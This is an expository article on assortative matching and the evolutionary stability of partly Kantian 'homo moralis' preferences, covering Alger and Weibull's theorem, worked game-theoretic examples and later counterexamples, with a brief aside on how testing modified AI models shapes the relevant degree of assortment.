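# Assortative matching and the evolutionary stability of Kantian reasoning

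## What it means to meet your own kind and to act on a rule for everyone

Assortative matching is the tendency of individuals to interact with their own kind more often than they would by chance. For example, siblings deal with each other, as do neighbours, and graduates often go into business with classmates. Biologists have known since the 1960s that such matching can keep costly cooperation alive. In *Homo Moralis*, the economists Alger and Weibull (2013) argued that when nobody can see what anybody else wants, assortative matching also favours people who care partly about their own gain and partly about acting on the rule that would serve best if everyone followed it. The second motive is called "Kantian", after Immanuel Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could will for all. Researchers dispute how far the result holds and whether real people have such a motive. It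 is also unclear whether any of this applies to AI agents, many of which are copies of one model.

### A game in which defecting always pays

Two strangers meet once and never again. Each can cooperate, which costs the agent 1 and gives its partner 2, or defect, which costs nothing and gives nothing. This is the donation game, which Iyer and Killingback (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, treat as the basic model of altruism. The agent's payoff depends on both choices:

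| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Agent defects** | 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does. It earns 2 instead of 1 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. Game theorists therefore say that defecting dominates. But two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

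The table shows material payoffs, the scores that determine which types spread. A type is the heritable trait under selection, such as a gene, a moral habit that children pick up from a parent, or a disposition that developers train into an AI model and then copy.

Bergstrom (2002) proves in *Evolution of Social Behavior* that cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma die out if partners meet at random. Random matching gives cooperators and defectors the same chances of drawing each kind of partner, and defectors do better with either kind. Defectors therefore leave more offspring in every period and eventually make up almost the whole population. Cooperation can survive only if the game is not really a prisoner's dilemma or if partners do not meet at random.

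The first escape from the prisoner's dilemma comes from counting payoffs over a longer period. In 1964 the biologist John Maynard Smith imagined mice that live in haystacks, with two founders settling each stack in spring. If one founder is aggressive and the other timid, the aggressive line wipes out the timid one before harvest. But two timid founders leave 1 + K times as many descendants as two aggressive ones. If K exceeds 1, a mouse with a timid companion leaves more descendants by being timid too, so a population of timid mice can persist even if founders pair at random. The payoffs over the whole summer then no longer form a prisoner's dilemma, even though a single quarrel looks like one. Anyone who applies these models therefore has to decide what counts as the payoff, and over what period it accumulates, before asking who meets whom.

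### Stability, and the gap between payoff and preference

Suppose almost everyone in a population has one type, the resident, and a few newcomers have another, the mutant. A resident type is evolutionarily stable if it earns more than any sufficiently rare mutant type. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973 for fixed strategies under random matching, and Alger and Weibull extended it to preferences and to any degree of assortment. Their version requires the resident to earn more in every equilibrium of the game between the two types, at every mutant share below some positive limit.

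A mutant that behaves exactly as the residents do earns what they earn, so if enough types are possible, no type is stable against all the others. The theorems therefore establish stability only against mutants that behave differently from the residents.

In the oldest models, an agent's type is a strategy, and the agent is genetically programmed to cooperate or defect. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992, the type is a preference. Agents choose whatever best suits their preferences, and the material payoffs of the resulting behaviour determine which preferences spread.

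An agent's utility and its material payoff can differ widely. For example, an agent who gets pleasure worth 3 from helping will cooperate with a defector in the donation game, because cooperating is worth −1 + 3 = 2 to this agent and defecting is worth 0. Its material payoff is still −1, and its type's share of the population shrinks. The approach also assumes that preferences change more slowly than actions, so that play settles into equilibrium before the mix of types shifts.

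*On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings*, a working paper by Bergstrom (1993), offers a sensible explanation for why selection would work on preferences instead of fixing acts directly. As long as circumstances stay the same, the two are indistinguishable, because an evolved preference produces the same act that evolution would otherwise have hard-wired. When circumstances change, agents with preferences can adjust, unlike agents whose acts are hard-wired.

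### Measuring how much more often like meets like

Assortment needs a number. Compare the chance that a resident's partner is a resident with the chance that a mutant's partner is a resident:

φ(ε) = Pr(resident partner, for a resident) − Pr(resident partner, for a mutant)

Here ε is the mutants' share of the population, and the index of assortativity, σ, is the limit of φ as ε goes to zero. A resident almost never meets a very rare mutant, so the first probability goes to 1, and σ equals the chance that a rare mutant's partner is another mutant of the same type. Under random matching that chance is zero.

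The index σ measures how much carrying a new type changes whom an agent meets, not how alike two partners are. In a large population of identical residents who meet at random, a resident almost always meets its exact likeness. But a rare mutant also almost always meets a resident, so the probability of meeting a resident is the same for both types and σ = 0.

Siblings are the clearest example. Suppose each child is equally likely to inherit its type from its mother or its father, independently of its siblings, and parents pair up without regard to type. A rare mutant child almost certainly has one mutant parent and one resident parent, so its sibling is a mutant with probability 1/2. At any mutant share, a resident child's chance of having a resident sibling is exactly one half higher than a mutant child's. If 1% of parents are mutants, for example, the chances are 99.5% and 49.5%. The inheritance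 can be genetic or cultural, since the calculation depends only on which parent the child got the trait from. For half-siblings the difference is 1/4.

Alger and Weibull also worked out a case without any kinship. Business students graduate in classes of 100 and then form partnerships in pairs. Now and then a teacher in one school changes what the course says about business ethics, and on average 40 of the 100 students in that class take up the new view. Half of all partnerships are between classmates. A convert's partner is then a classmate with probability 1/2, and 39 of the other 99 classmates are converts, which gives

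σ = 1/2 × 39/99 ≈ 0.2.

Partners from elsewhere add nothing, because with many schools they are practically all residents.

The index is only 0.2 even though classmates pair up half the time, because most classmates did not take up the new view. If 40 students in every class of every school had converted at once, a convert would be no likelier than anyone else to end up with a convert. Assortment between the two views would vanish, even though students still partnered with classmates as often as before. A positive index therefore requires both that a new type starts out in a cluster and that members of the cluster deal with each other. Alger and Weibull consider random matching unrealistic for most human dealings because it requires that the contacts through which people pick up values be uncorrelated with the contacts through which they do business.

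The index can also change with the mix of types. In a model by Bergstrom, each agent has a visible but imperfect label, "cooperator" or "defector", and agents choose partners by label. Everyone prefers a partner labelled "cooperator", so agents with the same label pair up. The index is positive when both types are common, but it falls to zero when cooperators are very rare or nearly universal. The labels therefore don't help a small number of cooperators, and the stable outcome Bergstrom found that includes cooperators also includes defectors.

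### The threshold of one half

Put a few cooperators into a population of defectors who play the donation game. The defectors almost always meet each other and earn 0. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability σ and earns 1, and otherwise meets a defector and earns −1. Its average payoff is

σ × 1 + (1 − σ) × (−1) = 2σ − 1,

which is above zero when σ is greater than 1/2. Rare cooperators invade if the index exceeds one half and fail if it is lower.

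When a few defectors enter a population of cooperators, the cooperators earn 1. A defector meets a cooperator with probability 1 − σ and earns 2, and otherwise earns 0, so it does worse than the cooperators when 2(1 − σ) < 1, which again means σ > 1/2. Iyer and Killingback derive an equation for the growth of a strategy's share when the level of assortment is constant. With these payoffs, the advantage of cooperating in that equation is 2σ − 1 at every mix of the two types, so the initial number of cooperators does not affect the direction of change.

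Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, is the same condition for relatives. Costly help spreads when br > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is their relatedness, the chance that a rare gene in one is also in the other.

With b = 2 and c = 1, full siblings are exactly at the threshold, so selection neither favours nor disfavours cooperation between them. The business students, with an index of 0.2, are well below it, and a rare cooperator among them would lose 0.6 per encounter on average.

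The donation game has a single threshold because the cost and benefit of helping do not depend on what the other player does. The prisoner's dilemma that Alger and Weibull use as an illustration has two thresholds. Its payoffs are 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for a lone defector and 2 for a lone cooperator. Among agents who either always cooperate or always defect, rare cooperators can invade once the index exceeds 1/3, and rare defectors can invade as long as it is below 1/2. Between those values each type can invade when rare, so the population ends up mixed.

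### From siblings to a general rule

The link to Kant came out of work on families. In *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings*, Bergstrom (1995) asked what behaviour towards a brother or sister could resist invasion by mutant genes. The 1993 working paper starts with an easier case. Suppose a species reproduces asexually and every mother has two daughters, who play a symmetric game with each other. Each daughter inherits her mother's strategy, so a mutant's daughters both play the mutant strategy. The strategy that does best against itself therefore wins in the long run, and sisters end up behaving as if each were certain that the other would copy her.

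With two parents, a rare mutant child shares its new strategy with only half its siblings on average, so its expected payoff is the average of what the strategy earns against itself and what it earns against the normal strategy. In equilibrium, siblings act as if they were maximising this average. Each does what would be best for itself if the other copied it with probability 1/2, a rule Bergstrom called semi-Kantian.

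Hamilton had earlier proposed that a sibling's fitness should count half as much as one's own. His rule and the semi-Kantian rule lead to the same choice when the effect of one sibling's help does not depend on what the other does, as in the donation game. In other games they can lead to different choices. The semi-Kantian rule protects a population against dominant mutant genes, which show their effect in a single copy, but Bergstrom found that recessive mutants may still invade.

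*The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bergstrom, 2003) extended the argument beyond the family. Its agents are hard-wired to cooperate or defect, and they meet by a random process that need not depend on kinship. The paper defined the index of assortativity, computed it for relatives under both genetic and cultural inheritance, and connected it to Hamilton's theory. For pairs with a constant index, Bergstrom's 2002 draft replaces the one half in the rule with the index itself. An agent following this rule acts as it would if it believed that its partner would mimic it with that probability and would otherwise behave like a random member of the population. Alger and Weibull's homo moralis has this rule as a preference, placing a fixed weight on the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does. Their theorem concerns when that preference is stable.

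### What economists take from Kant

Kant's categorical imperative says to act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to become a universal law. Bergstrom (2009), in *Ethics, Evolution, and Games among Neighbors*, expresses this as a formula for a game between two people with the same options. If u(x, y) is the payoff from doing x while the other person does y, the Kantian chooses x to maximise u(x, x), regardless of what the other person actually does.

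The Kantian rule differs from other golden rules. In one of Bergstrom's examples, two friends each consider buying the other an $80 bottle of scotch that the recipient would value at only $60. Someone who does unto others as they would have done to them buys the bottle, because they would like to receive one. A Kantian does not, because if both buy, both are $20 worse off. Someone who loves their neighbour as themselves, weighing both payoffs equally, would not buy it either. But they differ from a Kantian in a prisoner's dilemma where the total payoff is highest when exactly one player defects. There they want to do the opposite of what their neighbour does, while Kantians both cooperate.

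The rule also applies to unequal positions, provided people choose a plan before they know which position they will occupy. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two neighbours gets $100 and which gets $20. If both are averse to risk, the Kantian plan is for the winner to give the loser $40.

This leaves out much of Kant. His test applies to a maxim, a principle that includes the agent's reason for acting, whereas u(x, x) applies to a bare strategy. He asked whether one could will the maxim as a law without contradiction. In his best-known example, the false promise fails because promising would collapse if everybody made false promises. The economists' formula identifies only the common strategy that gives the players themselves the highest payoff. Two firms that both followed it would fix prices like a cartel, since that maximises each firm's profit when they act alike, and the effect on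 their customers would not count.

A categorical command also cannot come in degrees. A person who puts a weight of 0.2 on the universal rule and 0.8 on private gain has a taste for acting morally, which Kant would have counted as inclination rather than duty. These differences do not undermine the economics, but they mean that evidence for "Kantian" preferences in this literature is evidence for a weight on u(x, x) and has little bearing on whether people reason as Kant thought they should.

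### Reasoning about a twin

Imagining that the other person will do as you do is reasonable when that person is your copy. Philosophers call a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against your copy the twin prisoner's dilemma, and they disagree about it. Here the payoffs are those of the donation game.

Under causal decision theory, one chooses the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever one cannot influence. A causal reasoner cannot influence the twin's choice and earns 1 more by defecting whatever the twin chooses, so a causal reasoner defects.

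Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen, treating that choice as evidence about what others do. If the agent cooperates, its twin very probably does too, and if it defects, the twin very probably defects. The agent therefore expects a payoff of about 1 from cooperating and about 0 from defecting, so it cooperates.

Biology has a calculation similar to the evidential one. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the standard statement of the evidential view, weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, argued that expected fitness should be calculated this way whenever encounters are correlated. The invasion sum for the donation game has this form, since it weights a cooperator's payoffs by the probability of each kind of partner given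 that the agent itself cooperates. It is harder to say whether a stable preference therefore amounts to evidential reasoning, because the probabilities may differ.

In a large population of evidential reasoners, all copies of one another, individuals meet at random and cannot see each other's types. Each is right to treat its own choice as excellent evidence about its partner's, so they all cooperate and earn 1. A rare mutant that always defects meets these cooperators nearly every time and earns close to 2, so the defectors spread. Although nearly every resident plays against a copy of itself, the index of assortativity is zero because matching is random.

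## Theory: the proof that partly Kantian preferences are stable

Defectors could spread among the evidential reasoners because partners met at random. Rare defectors would have earned less if they had often met each other. In 2013 Alger and Weibull asked which established preference can resist rare newcomers at a given level of assortment. They found that it is homo moralis with a degree of morality κ equal to the index of assortment σ. The stable weight on the Kantian motive therefore depends on how people are matched, not on the game they play.

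### Private preferences and equilibrium play

In the model, members of a very large population meet in pairs and play the same symmetric game. The material payoff to an agent who plays x against a partner who plays y is π(x, y). Bergstrom's formula for the Kantian rule used u for this payoff, but from here on u stands for utility, which represents what an agent wants. The strategies must form a range without gaps, such as probabilities of cooperating or amounts of money to contribute, and payoffs must vary continuously with them.

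An agent's type is its utility function, and Alger and Weibull put almost no restrictions on it. Agents may be selfish, altruistic, averse to inequality, or fixated on one strategy regardless of their material payoff. Agents cannot see a partner's type, so a resident cannot treat mutants differently from other residents.

The population contains residents and a share ε of mutants, and they play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Agents know how likely they are to meet each type but not which type they are facing. In equilibrium, each type's strategy maximises its expected utility, given these probabilities and both types' strategies. Selection then favours the type with the higher material payoff.

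Suppose residents play x and mutants play y. As the mutants become very rare, the average payoffs approach these values:

- residents: π(x, x)
- mutants: (1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y)

Here σ is again a rare mutant's chance of meeting another mutant.

### The utility function

Homo moralis with degree of morality κ maximises

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The first term is the agent's payoff given what the partner actually does. The second is the payoff the agent would get if the partner did the same as the agent. Homo moralis has correct beliefs about the partner's action, y, and uses them in the first term. It does not expect the partner to copy it. The second term reflects how much it cares about acting on a rule that would work well for both.

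In the donation game, let x and y be the two agents' probabilities of cooperating. The payoff is then 2y − x, and the utility works out to

u(x, y) = 2(1 − κ)y + (2κ − 1)x.

The agent controls only x, so it cooperates if κ is above 1/2, defects if κ is below 1/2, and is indifferent at exactly 1/2. Similarly, rare cooperators could invade a population of defectors if σ is above 1/2.

### The theorem and its conditions

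Alger and Weibull's Theorem 1 has a stability half and an instability half.

The stability half concerns homo moralis with κ = σ, called homo hamiltonensis in honour of Hamilton. If this type has exactly one best reply to each strategy that a population made up only of it could play in equilibrium, it is evolutionarily stable against every type that, as a rare mutant, would behave differently from it.

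The instability half requires a rich set of types, meaning that for every strategy, some possible type strictly prefers it whatever the partner does. A resident type is then unstable if it has only one equilibrium strategy against its own kind and homo moralis with κ = σ would never settle on that strategy. In that case, some mutant earns more than the resident in every equilibrium once the mutants are rare enough.

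The donation game between full siblings shows why the stability half needs a unique best reply. Here σ = 1/2, so a homo moralis with κ = 1/2 is indifferent between all strategies. A population of them could settle on any probability of cooperating, and a mutant with any other probability would earn as much as the residents, so selection would not remove it.

### Why rare mutants cannot do better

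A rare mutant that plays y among residents who play x earns (1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y). The proof depends on the fact that this is also the utility a homo moralis with κ = σ would get from playing y against x.

So such a resident ranks its options by what a rare mutant would earn from each. In equilibrium it plays the best one, x, and its utility from x against x equals its material payoff, π(x, x). No mutant can therefore earn more than the residents, and if x is the only best reply, every mutant that plays something else earns strictly less. Alger and Weibull describe the residents as preempting mutants.

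The argument so far covers the limit in which the mutants' share is zero. Alger and Weibull use continuity to extend it to small positive shares. Payoffs change gradually as the mutants' share grows, and the equilibria at tiny shares lie close to equilibria of the limit. If residents earn strictly more than mutants in the limit, they therefore also do so for some range of shares above zero. The width of that range depends on the mutant.

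The proof of instability uses the same comparison in reverse. If the residents play a strategy that homo moralis with κ = σ would not choose, some other strategy gives that homo moralis a higher utility and hence gives a rare mutant a higher payoff. Since the set of types is rich, it includes a type that always plays this better strategy, and a few such mutants outperform the residents.

### A prisoner's dilemma with partial cooperation

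In the donation game the stable type switches from never cooperating to always cooperating at a single point. Most prisoner's dilemmas behave differently. Take Alger and Weibull's example again, with 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for a lone defector and 2 for a lone cooperator. With x and y again standing for probabilities of cooperating,

π(x, y) = 3 + 4y − x − xy.

Two agents who both play x each get π(x, x) = 3 + 3x − x², which is highest when both always cooperate. To find how a population of homo moralis plays, differentiate the utility with respect to the agent's own x and then set y equal to x. The result is

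(4κ − 1) − (1 + κ)x.

If κ is 1/4 or less, this is negative for every positive x, so everybody defects. If κ is 2/3 or more, it is positive for every x below 1, so everybody cooperates. In between, each agent cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is 2/3 at κ = 1/2.

Now suppose that σ is also 1/2, as it is for siblings, and test some mutants against residents who cooperate two thirds of the time:

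| Mutant's probability of cooperating | Payoff against residents | Payoff against mutants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.67 | 3.00 | 4.33 |
| 1/3 | 5.11 | 3.89 | 4.50 |
| 2/3 (same as residents) | 4.56 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 |

The selfish mutant in the top row exploits residents but does badly when it meets its own kind, which happens half the time. Homo kantiensis, in the bottom row, does well with its own kind but residents exploit it. In general, a mutant that cooperates with probability y earns ½(y − 2/3)² less than the residents.

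Mutants can invade other resident populations. Selfish residents defect and earn 3, while a rare mutant that always cooperates averages 3.5 among them. Without mutants, fully Kantian residents cooperate and earn 5, which is more than the stable population's 4.56. But a rare mutant that cooperates half the time averages 5.125 among them and spreads.

The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 differ from the 1/3 and 1/2 that apply to the same game when agents must either always cooperate or always defect. They differ because mutants can also mix the two actions. At σ = 0.3, a rare cooperator earns 2.9 among defectors, who earn 3, so it cannot invade. A mutant that cooperates a third of the time earns about 3.03, so it can invade. At σ = 0.6, mutants that always defect cannot invade a population of cooperators, but mutants that defect only occasionally can. Adding possible types makes it harder for a resident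 to be stable, and which types to include depends on the biology or culture being studied.

### Contributing to a public good, and giving to the poor

Partial morality has a gradual effect when people choose amounts. Suppose two people contribute x and y to a public good. Each gets a benefit B(x + y) from the total and pays a cost C(x) for their own contribution. Extra contributions bring less and less additional benefit, and cost more and more. Alger and Weibull show that two agents with the same degree of morality then have a unique equilibrium, in which each contributes the x that satisfies

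C′(x) = (1 + κ) × B′(2x).

The left side is the cost of contributing slightly more, and B′(2x) is the extra benefit each person gets from it. A selfish agent sets the two equal. Homo kantiensis counts the extra benefit twice, once for each of them, as a planner who cared equally about both would. For example, if the benefit is the square root of the total and the cost is the square of one's own contribution, a selfish agent contributes about 0.32, an agent with κ = 1/2 contributes 0.41, and homo kantiensis contributes 0.5.

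Similar reasoning applies when the two people end up in unequal positions, as long as each was equally likely to end up in either. In the example of the neighbours, a coin toss decides who gets $100 and who gets $20. A fully Kantian winner gives the other $40. If the value of money to each neighbour is the square root of the amount, a winner with κ = 1/2 gives only $4, and one with κ below about 0.45 gives nothing. Someone who studied only these gifts would therefore wrongly conclude that a partly moral person with κ = 0.4 was selfish.

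Alger and Weibull also consider the hawk-dove game, in which two animals contest a prize and risk injury if both fight. The probability of choosing to fight in the stable population is (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) times what it would be under random matching. For siblings, this factor is one third.

### When selfishness survives

The theorem also shows when homo oeconomicus is evolutionarily stable. Under random matching σ = 0, so homo moralis with κ = σ is homo oeconomicus, and the result agrees with earlier work by economists who assumed random matching and private preferences. If σ is positive, selfishness can still survive in two situations.

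Homo moralis with any degree of morality makes the same choice as homo oeconomicus when the partner's behaviour doesn't affect the agent's payoff. For example, when an agent chooses which crop to plant for its own use, π(x, y) equals π(x, x).

The other is that the moral weight is too small to change what the agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, selfish agents defect, and so does homo moralis with κ up to 1/4. So at σ = 0.2, the index Alger and Weibull calculated for the business students, mutants that cooperate could not invade a selfish population.

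A small moral weight changes behavior much more easily when agents choose amounts. At the best selfish contribution, the extra benefit and extra cost of contributing slightly more almost cancel out, so any positive weight on π(x, x) shifts the choice. Alger and Weibull conclude that selfishness can be stable only at σ = 0 if strategies are amounts, returns to one's own strategy diminish and each agent's payoff depends on what the other does. This holds when the selfish choice lies strictly inside the available range. If a selfish agent would contribute nothing and would lose noticeably by contributing a little, a small moral weight can leave the contribution at zero, as it leaves the defectors defecting.

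### Different morals for different company

The game's payoffs matter to the argument only through the strategies they lead agents to choose. The stable degree of morality is therefore σ in both a prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game, provided the matching process is the same. But people meet their relatives and their customers in different ways, so Alger and Weibull expect one person to have a separate degree of morality for each kind of interaction that the person can tell apart. It would be high within the family and close to zero in a large anonymous market.

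The same reasoning applies to group membership, if people can recognise it. Business students who cannot tell who their classmates are should have a degree of morality of about 0.2 towards everyone. If they can see who graduated with them, but not what those classmates believe, the index between classes is zero. A new ethical view starts in one class, so a convert who deals with someone from another class is sure to meet a resident. Between classmates the index is 39/99, or about 0.39, the chance that a given classmate of a convert has converted too.

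In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 2, students with a degree of morality of 0.2 would never cooperate. If they can recognise classmates, and their degree of morality is 0.39 towards classmates and 0 towards others, they cooperate with classmates about 41% of the time and always defect against outsiders. Alger and Weibull list language, ethnicity, nationality and religion among the traits to which this might apply, and admit that some of these may be controversial. The model predicts that people behave more morally towards those who look like them, even though appearance reveals nothing about any individual's values.

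The independence from payoffs also matters for policy. Psychologists and economists have long worried that paying people to do the right thing weakens their wish to do it. In this model, payment changes behaviour but does not change κ as long as the matching process stays the same. For example, if an outside body pays 1 to anyone who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, agents with κ = 0.2, who never cooperated before, cooperate two thirds of the time. Payment could still weaken people's wish to cooperate through channels the model leaves out, such as people reading a payment as a sign that others are selfish.

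### Groups larger than two

Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Evolution and Kantian morality*, extended the theorem to groups of any fixed size n in which a member's payoff depends on what the others do but not on which of them does it. The two-person formula had left open how morality should work in a larger group. Mixing one's own payoff with the payoff if everybody in the group acted alike is right only in special cases.

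In a group of five, a rare mutant may be with anywhere from zero to four other mutants, and the probabilities of these cases form the assortativity profile. Homo moralis considers what it would earn if none, one, two, three or all four of the others, picked at random, used its own strategy, and it weights these payoffs by its morality profile. The preference is evolutionarily stable when the morality profile equals the assortativity profile because, as with pairs, residents already do what would earn a rare mutant the most.

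The index alone no longer determines the stable preference. Suppose three people each decide whether to spend 1 on a project that gives every member 1.6 if at least two contribute. Residents never contribute, and rare mutants always do. If each of a mutant's two companions is independently a mutant with probability 1/2, at least one of them is a mutant three quarters of the time, and the mutant gets 0.75 × 1.6 − 1 = 0.2 on average. If the companions are always of the same type, and are equally likely to be mutants or residents, the mutant gets 0.5 × 1.6 − 1 = −0.2. The index is 1/2 in both cases, but contributors can invade only in the first.

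If the types of a mutant's companions are independent, a single number is enough again. Homo moralis then acts as if each other member would switch to its strategy with probability σ, independently of the rest. For the public good, the equilibrium condition becomes

C′(x) = [1 + (n − 1)σ] × B′(nx).

Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, an earlier version of the same work, used this condition to show that moral motivation need not weaken as groups grow. With the same square-root benefit and squared cost as before, selfish agents contribute 0.32 each in pairs and only 0.18 in groups of ten. With σ = 0.25, the contribution is 0.37 in pairs, falls slightly to 0.36 in groups of three, and then rises to 0.40 in groups of ten. Each additional member reduces the value of further contributions, but also adds someone who might act the same way. The calculation holds σ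 fixed, though, and larger groups may well bring together people who are less closely connected.

They also applied the condition to contests, where several people exert effort to win one prize. Effort falls steadily as σ rises and reaches zero at σ = 1. This makes the contestants better off, since someone wins the prize in any case, but an employer who runs the contest to get more work out of the staff would get less.

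In the stability half of the 2016 theorem, Alger and Weibull widened the class of mutants that count as behaving like the residents and claimed stability only against mutants outside it, so they did not need to assume a unique best reply. The siblings in the donation game fit this version trivially, because every mutant there counts as behaving like the residents. The proof of the instability half assumed that certain equilibria exist, which the stated conditions did not guarantee. In *Evolution and Kantian morality*, Alger and Weibull (2023) published a correction that proves instability under a stronger condition.

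### What the theorem can show about real agents

The theorem establishes which behaviour is stable, but not why agents behave that way. Alger and Weibull prove that if types are fixed strategies, selection leads to the same strategies that homo moralis with κ = σ would choose, as long as its best replies are unique. In the sibling example, an agent hard-wired to cooperate two thirds of the time behaves just like one that weighs its own gain against a universal rule, so an observer who sees only that game cannot tell them apart.

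Bergstrom points out that preferences adjust to new circumstances. If agents face many different games with the same index of assortativity, this gives some reason to expect selection to favour homo moralis over fixed responses. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it deals with one game at a time. The argument also assumes that no simpler preference does equally well, but altruism is an obvious one that might.

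Stability is also a local property. The theorem shows that a population made up entirely of one type can resist a small number of mutants of one other type, but not that a population starting from a different state will reach that one. The mutant that defeats the selfish residents may be a committed cooperator, and the theorem does not cover what happens after it has spread. It also does not cover populations that permanently contain several types, as most human populations probably do. Alger and Weibull left those for later work in their 2016 conclusion.

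The result also depends on the definitions in a less obvious way. If no equilibrium exists when the mutants are rare, the residents automatically earn more in every equilibrium, so they count as stable without having been tested. Equilibrium play is also a demanding assumption for agents who have just encountered a new type. Even within the 2013 theorem's own framework, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) presents a counterexample and proposes a repair.

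The theorem predicts that the degree of morality, κ, is higher in interactions where σ is higher. Testing this would require measuring σ for several kinds of interaction without using data on how people behave in them. Estimating κ from choices and then inferring that σ had the same value does not test the prediction.

The relevant σ is also the one that held while the preference was spreading. An experimenter who pairs strangers at random sets σ to zero in the laboratory, but the participants acquired their values earlier, in families, schools and villages. Finding that they have a positive κ therefore does not contradict the theorem. However, this means a theorist can always explain a result that doesn't fit by appealing to a past σ that nobody measured.

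For AI agents the relevant past is shorter and easier to document. Suppose a company deploys a million copies of one model, which negotiate mainly with each other. If the company then tries out a modified model in a few copies that negotiate only with the old model, σ = 0. If payoffs decide which model the company keeps, the theorem then favours homo oeconomicus. If the company instead tests the modified copies against each other half the time, σ is 1/2, although the deployed copies are just as similar to each other as before.

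## Theory: counterexamples, altruistic rivals and known preferences

Homo moralis with κ = σ resists rare mutants, but another preference might resist them just as well. Altruism is the obvious rival. An altruist puts weight on the partner's payoff:

u(x, y) = π(x, y) + α × π(y, x)

Here α is the degree of altruism, which runs from 0 to 1. An altruist cares what its act does to the actual partner, while homo moralis cares what would happen if the partner acted the same way. This makes no difference in the donation game, where cooperating instead of defecting raises an altruist's utility by 2α − 1. An altruist therefore starts to cooperate at α = 1/2, the same threshold as for homo moralis.

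### The same equilibrium, but different replies

The two motives agree in many other games too. Suppose both partners choose the same amount x, and consider a small increase. It changes the agent's own payoff directly, which matters equally to both types. Homo moralis also counts, with weight κ, what it would gain if the partner made the same increase. The altruist counts, with weight α, what the partner gains from the agent's increase. In a symmetric game those two gains are equal, so if α = κ both types are content with x under the same condition:

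π₁(x, x) + κ × π₂(x, x) = 0

Here π₁ is the effect of one's own strategy on one's payoff, and π₂ is the effect of the partner's strategy on it. Alger and Weibull pointed out this agreement, but they also stressed that the two types can reply differently to a partner who plays another strategy.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 2 shows how. Let κ and α both be 1/2. The best replies are:

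| Partner's probability of cooperating | Homo moralis cooperates with probability | Altruist cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | anything (indifferent) |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Altruists and Homo moralis both settle on cooperating two thirds of the time when matched with their own type. Against a partner who is certain to cooperate, an altruist defects, because defecting gains it 2 and costs the partner 3, and it counts only half of that cost. Homo moralis still cooperates half the time, because it dislikes the thought of both defecting. An experimenter could not tell the types apart by watching each play only its own kind, but could do so by telling participants what their partner was going to do.

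Kantians can also do less good than selfish people. Alger and Weibull describe a game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested to them, in which two players earn something only if they act differently:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 0 | 2 |
| **Agent plays B** | 1 | 0 |

In a country where everybody plays A, everybody earns 0. A selfish visitor plays B, which earns the visitor 1 and the host 2. An altruist with α = 1 also plays B, because a total of 3 is better than 0. A fully Kantian visitor looks for the strategy that would be best if both players used it. They would earn nothing if both played A or both played B, but an average of 3/4 each if both tossed a fair coin to choose between A and B. So the Kantian tosses a coin, and the host earns 1 on average instead of the 2 earned with a selfish visitor.

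Alger and Weibull accept that the hosts would rather meet the selfish visitor. They still consider the Kantian more moral in one sense, since it follows a principle that doesn't depend on who or where it is. As a remedy, they suggest first assigning the two players to roles by coin toss, so that a strategy can be a plan for both roles, such as "A in the first role, B in the second". Two Kantians with this plan earn 1.5 each on average.

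### Mutants that randomise

These games show that the two types can behave differently, but not which of them selection favours when they do. Akdeniz and colleagues tested this with a public good in which the larger of two contributions can count for more than the smaller:

π(x, y) = a × (x^β + y^β)^(1/β) − x²

At β = 1, the benefit depends only on the total contribution. As β rises, it depends more on the larger contribution, and in the limit it depends on that contribution alone. Akdeniz and colleagues chose a so that two equal contributions of x always give each partner a benefit of 4x.

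With β = 4 and σ = 1/2, homo moralis with κ = 1/2 contributes 1.5 and earns 3.75. A rare mutant that likes contributing 1.45 and 1.55 equally, and tosses a coin to choose between them, earns about 3.75124. This advantage is tiny, but a rare type can spread with any steady advantage.

Randomising benefits these mutants because unequal contributions produce slightly more than equal ones with the same total. When two of them meet, half the time one contributes 1.45 and the other 1.55. Homo moralis gives no weight to this gain, because its moral term covers only pairs in which both contribute the same amount.

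Akdeniz and colleagues called this a relatively minor failure of the theorem and proposed repairing it by admitting only mutants whose utility is concave at the relevant equilibria. This restriction excludes a mutant with two favourite contributions and makes the proof work, but there is no obvious reason why mutation should never produce such a type.

In a later version, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) accept that the theorem holds and criticize what it leaves out. The 2013 definition of equilibrium has every agent of a type play one definite strategy, which excludes the coin-tossing mutant. In the public-goods game, altruists also have no equilibrium of this kind once β exceeds 3, while homo moralis still has a definite contribution at β = 4 and β = 5. With no equilibrium to check, the definition classes homo moralis as stable against altruists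 by default, although nobody has worked out what the altruists would earn.

Akdeniz and colleagues found that, with β = 5 and σ = 1/2, altruists with α = 1/2 who may randomise earn more than homo moralis at every population share, from very rare to nearly universal.

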